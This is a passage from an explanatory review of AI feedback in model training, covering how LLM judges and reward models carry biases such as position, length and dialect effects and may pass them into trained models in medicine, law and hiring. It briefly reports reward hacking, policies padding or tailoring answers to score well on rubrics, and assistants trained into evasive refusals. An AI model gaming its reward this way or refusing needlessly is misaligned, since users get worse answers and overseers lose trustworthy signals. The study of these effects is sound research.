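# Bias and ethical risks of AI feedback in medicine, law and hiring, and what it would take to rely on it

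## What is AI feedback, and how did it reach medicine, law and hiring?

AI feedback is the use of one language model's judgements to train another. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. After first training the model on a very large body of text, developers adjust it to make its answers more useful and less harmful, which requires someone to judge those answers. People, many of them crowd workers, used to do the judging. Developers now use language models for much of it, which are faster and far cheaper. A language model that compares or scores outputs is an *LLM judge*, and an LLM judge whose verdicts train another model is an *AI labeller*.

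If the labeller consistently errs in one direction, the trained model may learn the error too. In medicine, legal work or hiring, that error can hurt people who had no part in the training. How the model could learn it depends on the training process, which is much the same whether a person or a machine does the judging.

### From a preference to a trained model

Developers usually begin by giving a model good answers to imitate. These answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single right one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking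 a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. A *preference label* is a record of the prompt, the two responses and which one was judged better.

A single label doesn't show why the annotator preferred an answer. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label would be the same whichever of these qualities led the annotator to choose it.

To turn many labels into a usable signal, developers assume that every response has a hidden quality score and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a verdict. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

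$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the hidden score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A *reward model* is a language model that developers have retrained to output this score. They adjust its parameters to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

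The reward model can then score answers that nobody has looked at, and this makes reinforcement learning possible. The model in training, called the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible response, writes answers, receives scores, and shifts towards the answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

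The last term, the *KL penalty*, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. β sets the penalty's weight, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates good judgement, and optimising the score without restraint can produce bad text that scores well, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

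The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. Neither formula has a term for who gave the label, so a physician's label and a chatbot's label enter the training in the same way.

### Where a language model replaces the human

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. A language model then chose between pairs of responses according to a given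 principle, such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team combined 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two fifths of the comparisons. They then trained one reward model on the mixture and continued as in RLHF.

An AI labeller's choice can include a degree of confidence. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked Google's PaLM 2 to pick response 1 or response 2 and used the probability of each digit as the label, for example 0.6 to 0.4. Asking the labeller to reason in writing first tended to improve its agreement with people. But Bai and colleagues found that after the labeller reasoned in writing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The team got better behaviour by limiting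 the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

AI feedback can also be used without a reward model. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeller rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating is used as the reward. In the usual set-up, the reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem, but any fault in the labeller affects the policy at every training step.

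Principles such as politeness give a labeller little to go on when two answers differ over a drug dose. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and wanted a wider group to rewrite them and fit them to each use. A *rubric* is a more specific instrument: a written list of criteria, often for one prompt, against which a judge scores a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two as levels of one scheme, with the constitution as the general expectation and the rubric as its version for the prompt at hand. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

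$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. On a rubric with two essential criteria, one important one and one pitfall, an answer that misses an essential safety check but gets the rest right still scores 0.72 out of 1.

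### The comparison with human feedback

Bai and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels, so their work could not settle whether AI labels alone were as good as human ones. Lee and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, in work that first appeared in 2023. For each task, they trained one small PaLM 2 model on human labels and another on labels from a much larger PaLM 2, and compared both with a baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning. Three human raters per item then ranked the answers or, for harmless dialogue, marked each as harmful or harmless. Because people tend to favour longer answers and the trained models wrote longer ones, the team also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

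| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, at equal length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, at equal length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

AI feedback did as well as human feedback on summaries and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness. A good part of the gain on summaries came from making them longer, equally so for both kinds of feedback.

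The AI labeller agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs, but the team had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 73 to 77% rate at which human annotators agree with each other on that dataset. The best agreement with human preferences was 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

It is unclear how much these agreement rates affect the trained model. A small labeller that agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs still produced a policy that raters preferred to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly worse than the 71% for the large labeller. Yet when two policies differed only in the labelling prompt, with agreement of 76% and 78%, raters preferred the one with the better labels 59% of the time. The first result suggests that the overall quality of a finished model may not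 reveal bad labels.

Cost explains much of the method's spread. Lee and colleagues put an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. Their human price was for crowd work and left out training and expertise. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label at less than a cent. Using specialist doctors or lawyers would widen the gap.

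None of the three tasks was about medicine, law or employment. Some of the Reddit posts touch on the law (one writer wants an adoption fee back because the kittens had a parasite), but the raters judged summaries of the posts, not answers to the legal questions.

### What the impact statement warned of

Lee and colleagues' impact statement is more directly relevant to professional use than their win rates are. They warn that biases in an off-the-shelf language model may transfer to the preference labels it produces, and that reinforcement learning on those labels may amplify the biases. They also say that in medicine, law and employment, human experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies should be considered the gold standard.

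Their experiments tested none of these claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Some bias will almost certainly transfer, since the labels are the model's output, but studies still need to measure which biases transfer and how large they are. Testing whether optimisation amplifies bias requires comparing the trained policy's bias with the bias in the labels. The gold-standard claim is partly a value judgement, but it also depends on experts agreeing with one another well enough to serve as a standard.

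Lee and colleagues single out these fields because models used there can do serious harm to people's lives. The stakes depend on the consequences of an answer and have little to do with how hard it is to produce. While a poor summary of a Reddit post wastes a minute, an unjust rejection or bad advice about a dose affects someone who did not choose the labeller and who has little chance of noticing a pattern from a single case.

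The effect of labelling errors on training depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are called *noise*. Suppose a labeller gets one verdict in five wrong at random. If careful judges would split 90 to 10 on a pair of responses, the labels will split 74 to 26. The better response still leads, so with enough labels the reward model will rank the pair correctly. *Labeller bias* is systematic error, and more labels do not correct it. Lee and colleagues found a clear case when they presented each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Their smallest labeller chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and in 99% of those it chose the second response. The largest did so in 18% of cases, mostly favouring the first response. The team had every pair judged in both orders and averaged the two results. This works because position is known to be irrelevant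 and is easy to swap.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. But human labels can be biased too. Bai and colleagues report that in Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the assistant trained on their labels became evasive.

Bias becomes *unfair* when it works against a group of people. A tendency to prefer the second response harms no particular group. A labeller that consistently marked down good advice to patients with poor English would be unfair, and this could easily be hidden in a single agreement figure. If the labeller matched experts on only 60% of cases for a group that makes up one case in twenty, and on 80% of all other cases, overall agreement would still be 79%.

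### Health models trained on rubric scores

AI feedback reached medicine before anyone had answered the question raised in the impact statement. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and had GPT-4o write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each, based on a reference answer. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model against these rubrics, and the scores were used to train that model. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on only 1-to-10 ratings from a judge.

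GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so part of the gain may reflect the model learning to suit this judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single number, which is less transparent than the weighted sum given above, where each criterion can be checked. Expertise still made a difference in a follow-up experiment, where rubrics written with a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for those written without one and 34.8% for those written by people.

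In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the health-services company Optum adapted physician-written criteria from HealthBench so they could be reused to train models. They grouped the criteria by meaning, had domain experts review the groups, and condensed them into 29 criteria. During training, one language model picks the criteria relevant to a prompt, and an LLM judge scores the response on each. To evaluate the trained models, the team used the physicians' original rubrics with GPT-4.1, a grader that HealthBench's developers had checked against physicians. The models scored higher than those trained on generic or machine-written rubrics and nearly as well as those trained on the physicians' original criteria.

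All selected criteria count equally, so training penalizes a safety lapse no more than a formatting lapse. A criterion that the selecting model leaves out has no influence. Yang and colleagues warn that their criteria may pass on or amplify biases in the source benchmark, to the disadvantage of underrepresented groups, and they recommend human oversight and regular bias audits.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses HealthBench, and describes training four Qwen3 models on 4,000 of its cases with a larger Qwen3 model as the main judge. Rubric scores are open to reward hacking too, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examine on medical questions. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes credit a response for a criterion it never addresses. *Scoring Higher, Answering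 Worse* states that its models are research artifacts without clinical validation. Such experiments show that developers can train health models this way, but not how many such models patients already use.

AI feedback can enter law and hiring less visibly, through general-purpose assistants. Lambert describes RLAIF as a default method in the later stages of language-model training, and Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. An employer who sorts applications with such an assistant, or a law firm that drafts with one, is therefore probably relying on AI feedback, and the people who wrote the criteria may never have considered recruitment or legal advice. Training models specifically for these fields is an easy next step. Gunjal and colleagues designed their method for tasks whose answers no program can check, and assessing a candidate or reviewing a contract is that kind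 of task.

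## What biases do AI labellers have, and where do they come from?

An AI labeller can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, judge less accurately for some groups of people, or overlook prejudice in the answers it compares. These faults cause different harms, and a test for one will usually miss the others.

Suppose a labeller compares two answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger:

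- "0.9 is greater than 0.11."
- "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

An AI labeller may prefer an answer because of an irrelevant feature, such as its confident tone, position, length or supposed author. If the labeller favours a confident tone, the model trained on its labels learns to sound confident. This makes the model worse for all its users but doesn't harm any particular group, unless the feature happens to correlate with group membership.

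Unequal accuracy does single out a group. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave a reward model one request in two varieties of English:

- "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"
- "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

With the first wording, the reward model scored a refusal highest, but with the second it gave the higher score to a reply that disclosed a PIN. An assistant trained on such scores could be less safe for speakers of the second variety, even if it never wrote anything prejudiced.

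Prejudice that a labeller overlooks can hurt people who never use the model. Imagine two comments on a job applicant:

- "At 58, she has led two software migrations."
- "At 58, she will struggle to learn new software."

An AI labeller that rates both comments as equally acceptable has missed an age stereotype, and its labels won't train a model to avoid that stereotype.

### How easily irrelevant features sway a judge

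*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when something irrelevant changes and the quality of the responses stays the same. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 counts as an error, since the judge may just be bad at arithmetic. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, applies 12 irrelevant changes to pairs of responses that people had already compared.

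For seven matters of style, a language model rewrote both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For gender and race, the team put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better response. A stronger model then rechecked these altered pairs, and the team dropped any whose original ranking no longer held. The three remaining changes left the responses alone and altered their order or surroundings. Each bias has between 291 and 500 test pairs, and the score is the share of correct verdicts that the change turns into wrong ones:

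$$\text{bias sensitivity rate}=\frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges: seven reward models and 11 language models that write out a verdict. The table gives the lowest, median and highest rate for each bias, in percent. The last three rows cover only the 11 language models, because a reward model scores each response separately.

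| Bias | What changes | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Worse response becomes longer | 11 | 31 | 74 |
| Authority | Worse response cites a source | 3 | 11 | 63 |
| Beauty | Worse response gets attractive formatting | 12 | 37 | 62 |
| Assertiveness | Worse response sounds certain | 6 | 21 | 68 |
| Sycophancy | Worse response agrees with or flatters the user | 8 | 19 | 50 |
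| Sentiment | Worse response gets an emotional tone | 3 | 11 | 51 |
| Concreteness | Worse response gains figures or technical terms | 1 | 17 | 75 |
| Gender | Better response opens with the writer's gender | 9 | 20 | 35 |
| Race | Better response opens with the writer's race | 13 | 24 | 55 |
| Bandwagon | Prompt claims most people prefer the worse response | 9 | 23 | 44 |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait, let me think" appears before the worse response | 7 | 12 | 34 |
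| Position | Worse response comes first | 8 | 25 | 53 |

Stronger judges generally did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 had overall rates of 10 to 12%, against 35% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four models retrained specifically for judging did worse than these leaders, at 24 to 42%. Part of each rate reflects instability rather than bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong ones to right ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 right verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong ones to right ones, a much clearer sign of bias.

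A model with a good overall score can still be prone to a specific bias. Citations misled o4-mini in only 6% of cases, while extra length misled it in 31% and a mention of race in 26%. Accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. Two reward models built on the same small Llama model were both right on 83% of the unaltered pairs, but their overall bias rates were 11% and 23%.

The gender and race figures need to be read cautiously, because the test compares a response that mentions the writer's identity with the same response without the mention. A judge that marks down any irrelevant personal remark will therefore get a high rate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models have picked up discriminatory associations, since these models had some of the highest rates. Showing that would require comparing responses that mention different identities, or comparing a mention of identity with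 an equally irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison by labelling both responses in a pair, for example one as a man's work and the other as a woman's, and then swapping the labels. Across six judges, most of them from 2024, the gender swap changed choices by at most about six percentage points, in no consistent direction. Ethnicity labels also had small and mixed effects. Other labels had much larger effects. On creative writing, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved one judge's choices by 74 points, and most judges favoured text labelled as written in 2025 over text labelled as written in 1950. GPT-4o favoured work attributed to an expert over work of unknown origin by 18 points. The studies used different identity wording, tasks and judges, so the conflict over gender and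 race remains unresolved.

The judges' written reasons mentioned the label in only about 10% of cases on factual questions and 2% on creative writing, so someone who audited a labeller by reading its explanations would miss most of the effect. A related bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours text written by itself or a related model, even without a label. This bias also matters for medical answers and résumés. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly compromise an evaluation.

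Some of these biases are smaller in newer models, but the improvement is uneven. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models available in April 2026. They showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, at 8.3 points, did worse than the much older GPT-4o, at 4.5. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is fair.

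A judge's net preference for one position can be small even when many of its verdicts reverse, because it may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each picked the better summary in 1,200 pairs. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

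Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they warn that they used a single judging prompt. They also measured ordinary differences in length, whereas Zhou and colleagues deliberately lengthened the worse answer. Deliberate lengthening is closer to reinforcement learning, where a policy will learn to pad bad answers if padding raises the reward.

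### Reward models and African American Language

Mire and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that preference scoring can be less accurate for one group. They compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with White Mainstream English, their name for what others call standard American English. They tested 17 reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Removing the programming tasks left 1,843 items.

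Two rule-based programs converted the prompts and responses into African American Language (AAL). One changes grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. The 17 models were right 70 to 89% of the time on the mainstream English versions, and all of them did worse on the AAL versions. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, which would mean a fifth more mistakes for a model that had been right 80% of the time. It was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

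Some of the mistakes concerned health. One prompt, identical in both versions, asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the responses were in mainstream English, a reward model favoured the one that warned of its limits and recommended a professional, but when they were in AAL, it favoured the one that cheerfully offered to read the results. Another prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. A different reward model favoured the response that offered sympathy and a referral to a vet when the responses were in mainstream English, but the one that flatly refused to help when they were in AAL.

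The team also tested whether reward models score AAL lower whatever the content. All 17 did so on the converted texts, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed on 2,365 human-written AAL texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a mainstream version written by a person. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. On a finer measure of how strongly a text resembled AAL, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more.

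This conflict weakens but does not refute the claim of a general bias against AAL. The human-written texts had no prompts and did not much resemble chatbot answers, so the reward models were scoring unfamiliar material. The converted texts had the right format but sounded artificial. In an earlier validation of the pronunciation program, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the penalty may therefore be due to the texts being unusual rather than to their use of AAL.

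The same doubt applies to the four-point loss of accuracy, which was measured only on converted texts. The figure also depends on the assumption that the response people preferred in mainstream English would still be the better one in AAL. Preference pairs written and judged by AAL speakers would settle both points, and Mire and colleagues call for such data.

When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above a reply in AAL. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But such a preference could not justify scoring worse advice above better advice.

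A later paper, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found smaller and less uniform effects. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in AAL. Eight showed a significant but small difference, whose direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher for the standard version of algorithm problems and for the AAL version of logic and planning problems. Because the answer stayed the same, the experiment did not test how well the models choose between a good and a bad answer, which is where Mire and colleagues found the loss.

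Language can also shift scores, sometimes in favour of less common languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges and reward models scored identical content higher in Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish. A fixed bonus for Hindi cancels out when both responses being compared are in Hindi. It could still distort training if the model being trained can choose its language, or distort decisions that require answers to reach a fixed pass mark.

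### Prejudice that judges overlook

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested how well language models recognise harmful stereotypes. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and left the others open. The team found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together unusually often, such as Jewish characters in financial professions and women in administrative jobs. The same 23 models and a panel of 247 people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 5, how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

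The models' ratings broadly followed the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But the models rated harm 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people did for stereotypes about age, income, education, employment status, religion and immigration, among others. They rated the harm of gender stereotypes slightly higher than people did. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, while class and age have had less attention.

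These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, and the panel is only a reference point because it was 90% white and from a single country. But the pattern was similar across American, European and Chinese developers, so replacing one company's labeller with another's, or letting several vote, may not remove the blind spot. Education, employment status and income also ranked high among the sources of the harmful stereotypes that models wrote most often. A model judging the output of similar models would therefore be weakest where correction is most needed. These traits come up constantly in recruitment and often in a patient's history.

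An AI judge can recognise that a text concerns a stereotype and still reason from prejudiced assumptions. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) calls this "second-order bias" and warns that it can obscure or legitimise the bias under review.

Judges also report bias where there is none. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) collected model responses to 3,822 prompts that probe for stereotypes, added five kinds of noise to the text, and had four judges assess the clean and noisy versions. The noise made the judges more likely to call a response biased. A developer who wants a labeller to catch more prejudice therefore has to count false positives as well as missed cases.

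### Pretraining and the choice of base model

Every AI labeller starts as a model trained to predict text, and it picks up some of its biases at that stage. Elle found that nine pretrained models predicted African American Language (AAL) less well than standard English with the same meaning. The average gap was 0.56 nats, a logarithmic unit, which means the models gave each fragment of AAL text a probability about 1.75 times lower. Scarce AAL in the training text is a likely cause, but Elle trained no models and so could not establish when the gap arises.

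Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed a bias through training. They examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They then used psychologists' lists of words to compare how the models ranked *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and *communion*, the care for relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In 27 negatively worded versions, such as asking for the worst thing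 ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the rankings reflect values.

One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, but the Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to "Love".

The team found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying models assign to these words, both before and after instruction training. To compare the models more directly, they used a result from the theory of RLHF. If training with a KL penalty turned a model $\pi_1$ into a model $\pi_2$, the reward must have been

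$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody ever trained one into the other. After adjusting for words that neither model would realistically use, the team found that this reward favours "Freedom" over "Love". The result held in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

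Training on preference data can remove some of the bias a reward model inherits from its base model. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen kept a distinct leaning even with that much data. Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept distinct leanings, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

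The experiments matter because the team could hold the preference data constant. Even with flawless labels from its own physicians, a hospital could still get a reward model with biases that come partly from the base model. However, preferring freedom to love is not unfair to anyone, and one-word answers are far from medical or legal advice. Nobody has measured how many preference pairs it would take to remove a bias about race, age or disability.

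### Human preferences, prompts and rubrics

Preference data also adds biases. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over the datasets behind their reward models and found little AAL, which may explain part of the loss of accuracy. They note that people unfamiliar with AAL often perceive it as rude or obscene, so collecting more labels from the same annotators could worsen the bias.

Better data helps reduce bias from irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues tested two generations of the Skywork reward model, both built on the same Llama model. The later one was trained on more preference data, which was also better filtered. Its overall bias rate was 11%, compared with 21% for the earlier one, but its rate for race fell only from 24% to 21%. Cleaning data for general quality evidently leaves some biases largely unchanged, and the team went on to train judges to resist specific biases.

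A developer can also bias a labeller through the examples in its prompt, without changing the model. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small Llama judge four worked examples, each with a verdict of Yes (accept the answer) or No. The judge then assessed a fixed set of answers to questions about videos, 200 from each of two datasets. Only the examples varied. The judge's verdicts were compared with those of two people who had assessed the same answers, with an AI model settling their disagreements.

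| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two Yes, two No (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples that leaned towards Yes pushed the judge's acceptance rate above the human consensus by 29.5 points on the first dataset and 19.5 points on the second. On the first, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven. Examples that leaned equally far towards No had no comparable effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans slightly towards Yes, so Yes examples add to this lean while No examples first have to cancel it. They did not measure this directly.

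The finding rests on one small judge and a single set of Yes-leaning examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets. But the set-up resembles rubric-based training, where a judge repeatedly decides whether a response meets a criterion. Developers tend to pick good answers as illustrations, which makes Yes more common among the examples. With a medical rubric, the judge could then credit a response for safety warnings it never gave. Balancing the examples is an easy precaution, but it doesn't make the judge reliable, because its agreement with people on individual answers was only fair even with balanced examples.

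The wording of the instructions also affects an AI labeller's judgements. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paraphrasing a prompt reversed the ranking of the models being tested, and reordering a rubric shifted the scores. A developer can find these accidental effects by trying several wordings. A biased criterion is harder to catch. If a hiring rubric rewards "professional language" and its author has only mainstream English in mind, a judge that marks down an applicant's dialect is applying the rubric correctly, so rewording the criterion will not expose the problem.

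## Does training pass on a labeller's bias, and does it make it stronger?

Training can pass a labeller's bias to the model, and in theory it can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the model. Experiments on fairly small models have produced both effects with biases such as a preference for self-praise. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much training amplifies an AI labeller's bias against a group of people, so concern about that rests on theory and related evidence.

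### Why more labels remove noise but not bias

Suppose careful judges would prefer the better of two responses with probability $P$, and a labeller reverses each verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The better response then wins this share of the labels:

$$P'=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the labeller reverses fewer than half of its verdicts, $P'$ stays on the same side of one half as $P$, so noise shrinks the better response's lead but doesn't reverse it.

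Reward models tolerate substantial random error in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted still scored 80% on the RewardBench benchmark, competitive with training on clean labels. With entirely random labels, it scored 53%, close to guessing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports similar robustness on four datasets. The reward models' predicted preferences moved towards 50% as the share of reversed labels grew, which is what the formula implies.

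Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of a consistent bias in human raters under stress, but the same arithmetic applies to any labeller. If a fifth of the labels are biased by 15 percentage points towards one kind of response, the average shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

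Adding labellers also helps less when their judgements are correlated. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A single AI labeller is a more extreme case, because all of its labels share the same faults.

Real errors are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, and reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Even random errors can therefore be unfair, because they can be more common for some users than for others. Suppose a labeller reverses 10% of its verdicts on prompts in mainstream English and 30% on prompts in another dialect. If careful judges would favour the better answer 90 to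 10, the labels would favour it 82 to 18 for the first group of users and 66 to 34 for the second. The reward model can still rank the answers correctly for both groups, but it learns a weaker preference for good answers to the second group.

### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% rate

The effect of optimisation follows from the training objective. For a single prompt, the objective is equal to

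$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, training can only improve the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the starting policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Christian and colleagues used the same relation in reverse when they asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

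Take two responses, A and B, that are equally good except that A has some feature. If the labeller picks A a fraction $q$ of the time, the Bradley-Terry model sets $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=q$, so the reward gap is

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

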